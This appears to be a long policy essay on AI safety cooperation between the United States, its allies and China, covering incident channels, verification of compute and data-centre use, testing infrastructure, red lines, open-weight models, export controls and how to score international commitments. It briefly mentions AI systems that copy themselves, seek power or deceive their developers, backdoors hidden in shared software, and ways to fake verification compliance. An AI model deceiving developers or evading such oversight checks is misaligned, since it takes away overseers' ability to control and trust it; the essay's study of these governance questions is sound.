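Trump's support for the channel is in tension with his other statements. When he and Xi agreed to it in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On the day he praised minimum guardrails in Shenzhen, he also said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance.

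These positions are partly compatible, because a phone line between governments places no limits on American companies and officials can compare testing methods without making any test compulsory. That may be part of why this area moved forward when others on the lists did not. Abiri argues that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since an alert helps only after something has gone wrong. He thinks an idea that has become American policy is an obstacle to this.

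Even the narrow version may need some regulation to work well. A government can warn a rival only about incidents it knows about, and a company whose model has just broken into someone else's computers has good reasons to keep quiet. Unless the law requires companies to report such incidents, Washington would have to rely on them to volunteer the information in time to pass it on.

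## Listed areas with little or no joint work

Bucknall and colleagues would class the incident channel among the safer projects for rivals, because it needs agreed procedures more than shared technology. Several other listed areas have seen much less activity. Caution might explain the difference, and we can use Bucknall and colleagues' risk analysis to roughly test that explanation.

### Four risks, four areas

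Bucknall and colleagues considered four ways in which joint safety work could hurt a country that takes part:

- It could make AI systems everywhere more capable, including of harm. Some safety techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also make it more useful.
- It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead.
- It could expose secrets about other strategic technology. Researchers who want to estimate what an AI-enabled cyberattack could do to a country's networks need to know a lot about those networks.
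- It could give a partner an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

The table gives their rating of each risk in four areas. "Protocols" are written procedures and good practices, including risk thresholds and standards for reporting incidents.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
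| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols do best because writing them mostly involves recording what all sides already know and requires no access to anyone's AI systems. The remaining danger is political, since governments and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own industries.

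Verification suits cooperation between rivals because a verifier checks an existing claim. A method for confirming how much computing power a training run used doesn't improve the model, and the two sides can agree beforehand which facts the method may reveal. The remaining worries are mostly about hardware. Engineers may need to know how a rival's chips work, and inspectors in a data centre may notice its security systems. A partner could also build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying people who find flaws. Some proposed devices would work without details of the chips they monitor.

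Evaluations are riskier because, as Sheehan also argues, a method for testing an ability can help build it. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. Tests for weapons skills also draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard. Shared infrastructure is also risky because a computing cluster built for safety research could be used just as well to train a harmful model.

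These ratings are judgements about very broad areas. Evaluations as a whole rate worse than verification, but a joint test for biased answers is surely safer than joint design of a chip's security features. The ratings don't cover two other listed subjects, safeguards for open-weight models and dedicated safety funding.

### Verification: many designs, few Chinese authors

Suppose two governments agree that certain data centres will run only approved models. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to check this:

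1. Devices on every cable between the computers and the outside world record a *hash*, or digital fingerprint, of all the data that pass. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but the operator can't alter the data later without creating a mismatch.
2. An auditor later picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to produce the matching data.
3. The data go to a secure facility that checks them against the rules without exposing them to the auditor.

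The auditor can check a random sample instead of all the recorded work. If 1 percent of the work breaks the rules and the auditor examines 300 pieces, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If only one piece in 10,000 breaks them, the chance falls to 3 percent. Both figures assume a complete record, which is why the design covers every cable.

Other designs put the check inside the chip. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding mechanisms to AI chips that would prove compliance with an international agreement and could enforce it automatically. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combined several methods in six layers, so that anyone cheating would have to get past more than one.

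The broadest assessment of verification is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They think states could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain hard to verify even then. The paper's 27 authors list 24 affiliations, none in China.

A fairly small group produced this literature. Miles Brundage contributed to Harack's and Baker's papers, and Onni Aarne to Petrie's and Harack's. Two of Petrie's co-authors, who work at a British government research agency, also reviewed the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a short brief for policymakers.

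Two searches of a large archive of research papers and four of the wider web, all in English, found no verification paper co-written by researchers at American and Chinese institutions. These few searches didn't cover Chinese-language work or check every author list, so they can't rule out such papers, though a prominent joint programme would probably have appeared.

The main meeting on the subject in 2026 also looks one-sided. On 17 May, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop in San Francisco for more than 100 researchers and engineers. The eleven speakers named in FAR.AI's *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) all came from American, British or Canadian organisations. FAR.AI doesn't name the attendees, so some may have come from China. However, the second Singapore exchange, where Chinese and Western scientists discussed verification hardware,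 began the next day, so nobody could have attended both in full.

Chinese scholars are nonetheless interested in verification. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) calls on scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to treat verifiable safety as a shared scientific project. Dong, of Tsinghua University, thinks it is a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating, because Cold War arms control relied on inspections where trust was missing. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also names verification hardware as an area of mutual interest, so verification between rivals has reached the stage of joint texts.

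### Secure testing infrastructure

*Confidential computing* partly protects both a developer's model and the testers' questions. The chip encrypts the data it is working on and produces evidence of which program is running, so both sides can inspect the testing program beforehand and learn only its final results.

Speakers at the San Francisco workshop described both progress and limits, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Current confidential computing generally can't handle the largest models, which need several terabytes of memory. It also offers limited protection against physical tampering with the chip, and users have to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys. Two American firms might accept that, but a Chinese developer would have good reason not to rely on keys held by an American chipmaker, and vice versa.

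The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests a data centre that the parties build and guard together. Allied institutes already share simpler infrastructure, namely the testing tools Inspect and Moonshot. Neither Bucknall and colleagues nor FAR.AI mentions a secure testing system built jointly by Americans and Chinese, but neither source was compiling a list of such projects, so one may exist.

Bengio and colleagues describe a gap between the secure infrastructure engineers could build and what companies use. The first step may therefore be to persuade domestic companies to use more secure infrastructure, before asking them to admit testers from a rival state.

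### Red lines

Scientists from both sides have worked together on the text of the red lines. The Safe AI Forum held the 2024 meeting in Beijing with the Beijing Academy of AI, and two of the academy's leaders took part alongside Bengio, Hinton and Yao, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Besides self-copying and cyberattacks, the red lines cover systems that improve themselves, seek power, deceive their developers or help with weapons.

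Agreement gets harder as more people join the discussion. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven subjects that participants proposed for red lines. Several match the Beijing list, but others, such as psychological exploitation, military escalation and human rights, go well beyond it. The Future Society notes that the proposals don't represent a full consensus. A ban on AI that violates human rights would require the American and Chinese governments to agree on what those rights are, and they have not done so in other fields.

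The two governments have one narrow red line, the 2024 statement that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed extending it to other nuclear powers, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The statement was probably easier to agree on because it concerns who makes a decision and required no measurement of what an AI system can do. A rule against self-copying would need a test, and officials would have to decide, for example, how much help the system may receive and how often it must succeed to count as able to copy itself.

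At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. China also has its own voluntary commitments, organised by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, with 17 companies in the first group of signatories. Bucknall and colleagues, who cite both sets, suggest that governments could agree on how to judge companies' safety frameworks. Comparing the two sets would be a modest joint project that needs no access to anyone's models.

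### Open-weight models

Bengio and colleagues report that the best open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier on common benchmarks. Anyone can remove these models' safeguards, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Bengio and colleagues therefore consider the risks of open-weight models a matter of shared international interest. Staff of Alibaba and Meta, which have released widely used open-weight models, contributed to Bengio and colleagues' document, so this area too has a joint text.

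Bengio and colleagues name no US–Chinese project to develop such safeguards. But they were reviewing methods and had no particular reason to record who worked with whom, so some joint work may have gone unnoticed.

Joint projects also matter less in this area than in others, because an American team can download a Chinese model and test it without permission. The developer's help matters most before release. Developers seldom test how harmful a model could become if someone deliberately retrained it, and a partner abroad could help them run those tests while they can still decide not to release the model.

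In the risk analysis, methods that remove dangerous knowledge would probably rate well on the first two risks because they shouldn't make a model more capable. But a list of texts to filter out of the training data also shows which texts are useful for building a weapon. Researchers could share the filtering method and let each country keep its own list.

American politics could make even separate work harder. In July 2026, policymakers in Washington were debating a possible ban on Chinese models, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's Greg Brockman indicated that he opposed it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted an open letter, signed by Meta and Microsoft, in favour of open-weight models. A ban on commercial use wouldn't necessarily stop researchers from studying the models, but it would give American companies less reason to fund that research.

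### Safety funding

The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 wanted many governments and philanthropists to fund research on verification, so that no single country would control it, according to IT-Online. The money available in 2026 came from narrower sources. FAR.AI lists small research grants from the workshop's organisers, a programme by the funder Coefficient Giving for people starting new organisations, and a call for proposals from the Institute for Progress, which pays $10,000 for each winning proposal. There is also some government money. At a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat verification devices and publishes both its failures and its successes, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

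None of these is a joint fund of rival governments. The list is short, so such a fund may still exist, but these are examples of what researchers in the field could apply for. A joint fund would also avoid the main technical obstacle, which is verification. Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because the institutions that manage shared money usually give their members enough information to see how it is spent.

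### Do the safest areas show the most joint work?

The next table sets the overall ratings beside the most advanced work in each area.

| Area | Risk between rivals | Among the United States and its allies | Between the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Lowest | Joint guidance on testing | An official agreement to set up an incident channel, and several joint texts |
| Verification | Low | Joint research papers | Joint texts that call for it |
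| Evaluations | Higher | Three rounds of joint tests, plus later work | Joint texts, and an American hope of exchanging practices |
| Infrastructure | Highest | Shared testing tools | Joint texts that call for it |

Evaluation, one of the two riskier areas, has the most joint work overall, but allies did nearly all of the official work. That doesn't contradict the risk ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, which concern cooperation between rivals. The American and Chinese governments have gone furthest on protocols, the area rated least risky. University researchers in the two countries have likewise written papers together on bias in AI, a subject that exposes few secrets.

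Verification is the exception because it rates almost as well as protocols, but rivals have done no more joint work on it than on infrastructure. Four areas are too few to establish a pattern, and a private project could change this finding. Still, if caution were the main reason for the gaps, rivals should have done more on verification than on the riskier areas.

### Secrecy, money and immature science

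Secrecy explains part of the gap on verification. Few governments would let a rival's engineers study the chips in their most sensitive data centres. But much of the research is public. Some researchers work on *zero-knowledge proofs*, a mathematical way to show that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Others work on re-running part of a model's computation to check whether the results match. American and Chinese researchers could publish together on either subject without exchanging secrets. The English-language searches found no such joint papers, but were too limited to rule them out.

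Suspicion about the technology's purpose may be the bigger problem. A chip that can prove where it is and what it is doing could help verify a treaty, but it could also help the United States enforce its export controls. Bucknall and colleagues cite studies of chip mechanisms, including one on using them to exempt certain chips from those controls. Dong complains that American safety terms have given export controls "a respectable name". A Chinese laboratory that helped design such a chip might be helping the United States restrict its access to chips.

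Lack of money is a weaker explanation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates of what it would take to produce verification hardware that works between states at scale. These ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Even several times the optimistic figure would be small for an industry whose investments in 2026 were on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy, according to Bengio and colleagues. Individual research groups may well be short of money, but the governments and large companies involved could afford the work if they wanted it.

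The science is immature. Zero-knowledge proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than the work they check, though researchers at the San Francisco workshop reported rapid progress. Checking a model's work by re-running it is difficult because the same input can produce slightly different outputs. Sensors that measure a chip's power use are harder to fool from inside the machine, but they show only roughly what the chip is doing. The chip itself may also be compromised. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* surveys ways to detect tampering during design and production and concludes that none is sufficient alone.

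Human inspections are much closer to ready. They face no technological obstacle, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), although they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Two governments could therefore start by letting inspectors count the chips in one unimportant data centre.

States don't yet use these mechanisms with each other because the science is immature. That doesn't explain why rivals aren't developing them together, since joint research is meant for unsolved problems. Delay is also a problem because some of the research has to be done in sequence and more money later won't speed it up much, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns.

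### No agreement to verify

The most convincing explanation for the lack of joint work on verification is that no government has asked for verification tools. American and Soviet scientists ran the Joint Verification Experiment when their governments had already negotiated limits on nuclear tests and needed ways to check compliance. The American and Chinese governments have no agreement that restricts how either country develops AI, so an engineer who builds a verification device has to guess what it should verify.

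Amodo, an engineering company that is building a trial system, can try to prove that a set of chips is only running finished models, that a model is the one evaluators approved, or that a training run uses the agreed data. Some tools serve only one of these purposes, so Amodo asks companies and governments which they want most. Amodo would gain from government orders, but its question suggests that no official customer has given it a specification.

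Demand may be growing. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing the most advanced AI development. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do so, according to Fortune (2026). According to FAR.AI, companies already want a narrower tool that would show whether an insider has altered a model in use, and Anthropic has promised a prototype that would tie each output to a particular version of a model. But a company can build such a tool without a foreign partner, so this demand won't necessarily lead to joint work.

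Harack and colleagues argue that verification technology could come before a treaty and create its own demand. Towards the end of the Cold War, new ways to verify missiles widened the range of agreements available and helped make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. If they are right, governments that wait for a treaty before funding verification may never get one. Their case for early investment is strong, but officials neglect the subject because the benefit depends on an agreement that nobody has yet negotiated.

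### What the law restricts

Two recent measures affect joint work, one from each country. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

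The American rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. It closes a route that let Chinese developers use American chips abroad without importing them. The rule covers hardware, so it shouldn't by itself stop anyone from writing a paper or comparing test results with a Chinese colleague.

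The table shows how the two measures would probably affect four kinds of joint project. Lawyers would need the full texts to be sure.

| Joint project | China's draft controls | The American chip rule |
|---|---|---|
| A paper that builds on published methods | Published material is exempt, but new technical details might not be | No obvious effect |
| An American test of a Chinese model over the internet | Outside the draft | No obvious effect |
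| A test of a restricted, unreleased Chinese model on a computer abroad | Probably covered | Depends on the chips and on who uses them |
| A shared data centre in a neutral country | May cover Chinese cluster technology | Probably needs a licence if Chinese companies use much of its computing power |

The law therefore has the most effect on shared infrastructure and on verification trials that need advanced chips, and almost none on protocols. But both measures date from late 2026, so they can't be the reason rivals did so little in the three years after Bletchley.

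Older export controls could have had more influence. Bucknall and colleagues note that the American export control list includes encryption software, and verification depends heavily on cryptography. A cautious university lawyer might therefore worry about a joint verification project, even though Bucknall and colleagues consider verification one of the safest areas for cooperation.

Uncertainty can discourage a project that the law allows. In August 2026, American senators warned that the government might restrict access to American models without notice and based on unpublished requirements (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They were thinking mainly of customers and allies. A Chinese university that wanted to help test an American model could be even less sure of keeping its access until the test was over.

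## How a list of cooperation areas should be judged

Whether countries act on a listed cooperation area may not show whether the list succeeded. The allies might have tested models together without any list, and the lists may still be changing what officials think, despite the lack of joint work on verification. Scholars who study treaties have argued about the same difficulty since the 1990s.

### Kept promises and easy promises

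States mostly keep their international agreements, even though other states rarely punish them for breaking one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept this finding but doubt that it means much, because states choose which agreements to make and seldom put great effort into negotiating one they expect to break. A good compliance record may only show that states promised what they would have done anyway.

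Their illustration is a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 percent less than before, and fifteen in a district without cuts. The orchestras make about the same number of mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her district's orchestras may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. She can't learn much from counting mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

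For treaties, the equivalent of difficulty is what Downs and colleagues call *depth of cooperation*, the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Because this cannot be observed directly, Downs and colleagues suggest estimating it from conditions on the day of signing or from the trend in the years before.

Deep agreements are also harder to sustain. In one model of trade treaties, two countries have tariffs of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut them, but each gains more by cheating while the other keeps its word. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and with the model's values, even the threat of a permanent return to full tariffs can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The AI lists carry no penalties, so by this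 reasoning governments will keep only shallow promises in any area where they gain by cheating.

In some areas, governments have little to gain by breaking an agreement. Once two governments use the same format for incident reports, for example, neither gains much by switching to another. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if most important agreements are like this. A perfect compliance record therefore means different things in different areas. A common definition can be useful even if it is easy to adopt. A limit on which models a country may train would give both sides a strong reason to cheat, so a promise to respect one would be much better evidence of cooperation.

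### Agreements that change behaviour

Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and the other scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticise think that agreements do more than record what states already intended. In their view, states mostly break rules because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply, or circumstances change. Members of an agreement then consult, help each other and disclose more about what they are doing. Disclosure matters most, because a state gains less from cheating if it expects others to find out, even if nobody punishes it.

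The Network's work fits this account quite well. Its member institutes tested AI agents in Telugu, which the leaders in Seoul had not promised, because the institutes kept meeting and problems in each exercise gave them a reason to run the next. An outsider measuring the depth of the Seoul text in May 2024 would have found almost none and missed this later work.

But Downs and colleagues have evidence that such a process has limits. As trade rules became stricter, governments strengthened the penalties. Under the old trade agreement, GATT, members used sanctions only once, because the accused country could veto them. Its successor, the World Trade Organization, authorises retaliation unless every member objects. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which many specialists consider the most ambitious arms control agreement, also had the most violations. A broken promise can therefore be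 a sign that governments attempted something difficult.

The record of AI cooperation can't settle this argument yet, because governments have so far asked little of each other. Both sides would expect them to meet such small demands without penalties.

### How experts change policy

The political scientist Peter Haas gave a reason for patience in 1992, when he described *epistemic communities*, networks of experts who agree on what causes a problem and roughly what governments should do about it. Officials facing an unfamiliar danger turn to these experts, who help them work out their own country's interests. The network's influence lasts if its members take posts in government agencies and international bodies. This process takes time, and much of it happens without a new agreement.

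Haas credited an expert community with helping to bring about the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Downs and colleagues, however, cite economists who found that the treaty mainly formalized cuts that polluters were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the reductions came before ratification. Both could be right, since the treaty would look shallow if scientists had already persuaded governments and companies that the chemicals were dangerous.

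The same could happen with AI. Suppose scientists' meetings convince American and Chinese officials that AI agents need reliable off-switches, and each government then writes its own rule. The meetings would have mattered, even though a later treaty on off-switches would change very little and there might be no joint project to count.

Chemists first warned about the ozone layer in 1974, thirteen years before the Montreal Protocol. On that schedule, the first IDAIS statement, published in 2023, could take until 2036 to lead to a comparable agreement. AI is developing too quickly for that to be much comfort, and a list with no effect looks the same in its early years as one with a slow effect. Waiting is easier to justify if there are early signs of influence, such as an official definition that came from a scientists' text.

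### How the G7 Research Group scores promises

The G7 Research Group, a network of volunteers based at the University of Toronto, has checked since 1996 whether leaders keep the promises they make at G7 summits. Its method, set out in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), works as follows:

1. Analysts pick out the commitments in the summit's documents. A commitment must be specific, concern the future and bind the members themselves. "We will" normally qualifies, but "we recognize the importance of" does not.
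2. They choose a manageable number that represent the summit as a whole.
3. For each one, they write down what would count as full and partial compliance.
4. They search public sources for what each government did between that summit and the next.
5. They give each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for no progress or for acting against the promise.

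*2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of the 148 commitments from the 2025 summit in Canada and found an average score of +0.61, or 80 percent. The percentage is calculated by adding 1 to the average, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100. If every government had started on every promise and finished none, the score would have been 50 percent, so 80 percent doesn't mean that governments kept four promises in five.

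The method is good for comparing governments that made the same promise. For example, the European Union averaged 95 percent and Japan 65 percent. The method is also more disciplined than commentary, because the analysts have to state their criteria and sources. None of the 20 commitments was about AI safety, although two were about using AI in small businesses and in energy.

The scores don't show whether a summit caused anything, and the Global Governance Program doesn't require analysts to prove that it did. A government that ratified a treaty before a summit gets full marks for a promise to ratify it, provided it doesn't withdraw. In Downs's terms, that promise has zero depth for that government. Analysts must also give −1 when a thorough search finds no evidence. This rule is a reasonable way to encourage openness, but it would give −1 to two governments that had set up a confidential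 alert line.

Vague promises can score very well. Every member got full marks for "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature". The lowest score, 31 percent, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, which readers could check by looking for the document.

In March 2026, John Kirton, who wrote the manual's preface, tried to account for how ambitious each commitment was. He sorted commitments by their verbs, classing promises to "promote" or "implement" something as ambitious and those to "continue" or "explore" as less ambitious, and he halved the scores of the less ambitious group. He reported interim compliance of 78 percent for the ambitious commitments from the 2025 summit and 35 percent for the rest, and called the result perhaps paradoxical. Most of the gap comes from the halving. Without it, the less ambitious group scores about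 70 percent, and the weighted average is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 70 = 74.8, which matches the 75 percent the analysts originally found.

The verb in a commitment is a poor measure of its depth. Under Kirton's rule, promoting investment in quantum technology counts as ambitious, although governments with quantum industries would probably do it anyway. None of the eight members fully complied with the promise to develop a roadmap, which the rule classes as unambitious.

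The method gives odd results for the AI lists as well. The leaders in Seoul introduced their cooperation areas with the words "may include", so analysts would probably not count them as commitments. Suppose they did, and gave full marks to any party that joined a joint testing exercise within a year. Nine of the eleven parties did so. Germany and Italy had no seats of their own in the Network, so they would get −1 each:

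- Average: (9 − 2) / 11 = +0.64
- Percentage: (0.64 + 1) / 2 = 82 percent

If the analysts instead gave Germany and Italy partial credit for the EU's participation, the score would rise to 91 percent. Either figure would look impressive beside the G7's 80 percent, but would not account for China's absence or for the fact that Britain and the United States had planned a joint test before the summit.

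### Two agreements from Moscow in 1972

At a summit in Moscow in May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology. Like the AI lists, it covered subjects that rivals could research together. The two governments began with six: energy, chemical catalysis, water resources, agricultural research, the use of microbes to make useful substances, and the use of computers in management. A joint commission of officials oversaw the programme, and working groups of scientists from both countries ran the projects.

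The catalysis group has a reputation as one of the more productive groups. American critics complained that the Soviet Union gained more from the exchanges overall, and people have the same worry about AI research with China. The governments renewed the agreement in 1977. Good organisation had kept the work going for a decade, but the Reagan administration let the agreement lapse in 1982 in response to martial law in Poland, which was unrelated to the research.

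Joint work is easier to attribute to a government agreement in the Soviet case than in AI. Soviet scientists needed official permission to travel or to work with Americans, and earlier contacts ran mostly through small exchange programmes, so much of the joint work would probably not have happened without an agreement between the governments. An American AI researcher can email a potential co-author at Tsinghua without any such agreement.

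Two days after the science agreement, the same governments signed an interim agreement on nuclear missiles, a far more dangerous subject. Downs and colleagues consider the missile agreement shallow. It froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Both sides could still add missiles on submarines and improve their existing missiles. The agreement on catalysts and water may have changed what scientists did more than the missile agreement changed either arsenal, so the seriousness of a subject is a poor guide to how much an agreement about it achieves.

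### Seven tests

These arguments suggest seven things to look for in a list of cooperation areas.

1. **A body responsible.** If no office has the task, nobody has failed when nothing happens. The joint commission did this job in 1972.
2. **Money.** Joint experiments need staff and computing power, and a budget shows that a government has given up something else.
3. **A deadline.** Without one, supporters can always say that it is too early to judge.
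4. **An output that outsiders can check**, such as a data set, a test result or an alert line that both sides have tried out.
5. **Participation by both rivals**, for any list that is meant to bring rivals together.
6. **A baseline.** Someone should record what was already happening, and what people had already planned, before the list appeared.
7. **A later report on progress**, including the areas where nothing happened.

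A deadline may do little to make governments act. *G7 France*, a collection of articles for the 2026 summit in Évian, reports 76 percent compliance for climate commitments with a deadline and 74 percent for all climate commitments. In the same collection, Kokotsis reports a similarly small difference in energy between strongly worded commitments (86 percent) and weakly worded ones (81 percent). These are simple averages, and governments may set deadlines for harder tasks, so the true effect could be larger. In a list of cooperation areas, a deadline is useful mainly because outsiders know when to check for progress.

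Only the baseline, meaning what governments would have done anyway, deals directly with the problem of easy promises. In joint testing, for example, the institutes completed three exercises after Seoul, but the first closely resembled a test that the American and British governments had already planned. By this rough count, Seoul accounts for at most two exercises, plus the wider membership of the group.

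Baselines can also go out of date, as Downs and colleagues found with the large cuts in nuclear missiles around 1990. The cuts look very deep compared with earlier Soviet behaviour, but by then the Soviet system that had built the missiles was disappearing. Judging the American and Chinese governments' agreement to set up an incident channel raises a similar problem, because alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model changed what both governments wanted. Using a baseline from 2025 would attribute the effect of Mythos to the lists. A better comparison would be with AI risks that no list named, to see whether the two governments responded to those more slowly.

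### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the newest government text of this kind. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting where it was agreed on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

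The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test results, benchmarking tools and methods for attacking safeguards. Developers committed to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

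Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the subjects on which the signatories want immediate results. The Canadian version has the same sentence without the word "verification". Including verification is a step forward from the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but the signatories gave no details of what they would do about it.

Incident reporting has the widest gap between stated ambition and specific provisions. The signatories describe results in this area as urgent and say they are committed to early warning systems, but their specific provisions only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Under the G7 Research Group's rules, the promise to publish findings would probably count as a commitment, but the wording on incidents would not.

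Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as weak. The criticism is fair because the signatories set no common risk limits or penalties. But penalties matter less for a shared repository than for a limit on dangerous models, because a company that has agreed to publish harmless test results gains little by withholding them.

### Applying the tests

The table applies the seven tests to the Paris Call and two older documents. The entries describe each document and what its supporters have done about it so far.

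| Test | Seoul Statement of Intent (May 2024) | Singapore Consensus (2025) | Paris Call (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body responsible | Not in the text, but the Network later took on much of the work | None for carrying out the research | None, though signatories see a role for the Network |
| Money | None promised | None promised | None promised |
| Deadline | None | None | None |
| Checkable output | In part: joint evaluations and data sets, as possible steps | Few | Yes: a public repository and findings in a standard format |
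| Both rivals | No, China was absent | Yes, but people took part as individuals | No, neither signed |
| Baseline | None | For the science, but not for cooperation | None |
| Progress report | Only on particular projects | In part: the 2026 edition | None planned |

The wording of the Seoul statement is weak, yet the parties to it have done the most joint work. Their governments separately supplied what the text lacked, because they already had, or were setting up, institutes with staff, budgets and a reason to test models. A list should therefore not be judged only by its wording. The case also supports Downs's argument, since the leaders had named work that their own agencies were well placed to do.

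The Paris Call could succeed in the same way if the Network or one of its members takes charge of the repository. Its success would again need to be judged against what is already public. Singapore has put data sets from the joint exercises online, and the institutes have published their reports. A repository that only gathered these in one place would be convenient but would add little. Companies' previously unpublished results, in a format that let outsiders compare models, would be stronger evidence of success.

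It is far too early to say whether this will happen. A progress report could be presented at the G20 in 2027, where Britain wants to promote international AI standards, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China are both G20 members, so a report there would at least reach the two governments that did not join the Paris text.

Adding up the passes would be a mistake, because a document could pass six tests by organising, funding and reporting on work that was going to happen anyway, while another could fail most of them and still get American and Chinese engineers to agree on a method for checking how many chips a data centre contains. For judging cooperation between rivals, the participation and baseline tests should count for more than the others.

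### Research agendas are different

People who write research agendas can object that these tests treat their work as a broken promise. They didn't commit anyone to anything, and they can't set a deadline for solving a problem that may have no solution. A team that tries a promising method and finds that it fails has also made progress, though the tests might not count it. Some research may also be best done in one country, and requiring a joint project would then only slow it down.

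The objection is right, and scoring agendas as promises could also do harm. Scientists who expected to be marked down for unfinished work would list easier problems, much as the orchestras switched to easier music, and the next agenda would be less useful despite having a better record.

Even so, an agenda shouldn't escape judgement altogether. The tests can ask how well people maintain and use it:

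| Test | Version for a research agenda | The 2025 Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Body responsible | Someone keeps it up to date | Yes, the organisers revised it in 2026 |
| Money | Funders say which grants it influenced | Not yet: Singapore's minister mentioned offers but no names or amounts |
| Deadline | The authors review it regularly | So far: a second edition came about a year later |
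| Checkable output | Readers can tell what would count as progress | For some problems, such as resistance to tampering |
| Both rivals | Researchers from both sides help to choose the priorities | Yes |
| Baseline | It describes the state of each problem at the start | Largely, since most of it is a survey |
| Progress report | A later edition explains what advanced and why topics were dropped | In part: it has updates on the science but no reasons for the cuts |

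The Singapore Consensus does much better on these terms. The most useful improvement would take little effort. When a future version drops a subject such as corrigibility, it could state whether researchers had solved it, lost interest or failed to agree. Dropping a topic can be the right decision. The Global Governance Program similarly accepts that governments may be wise to abandon a promise when they learn of a better way to solve the problem.

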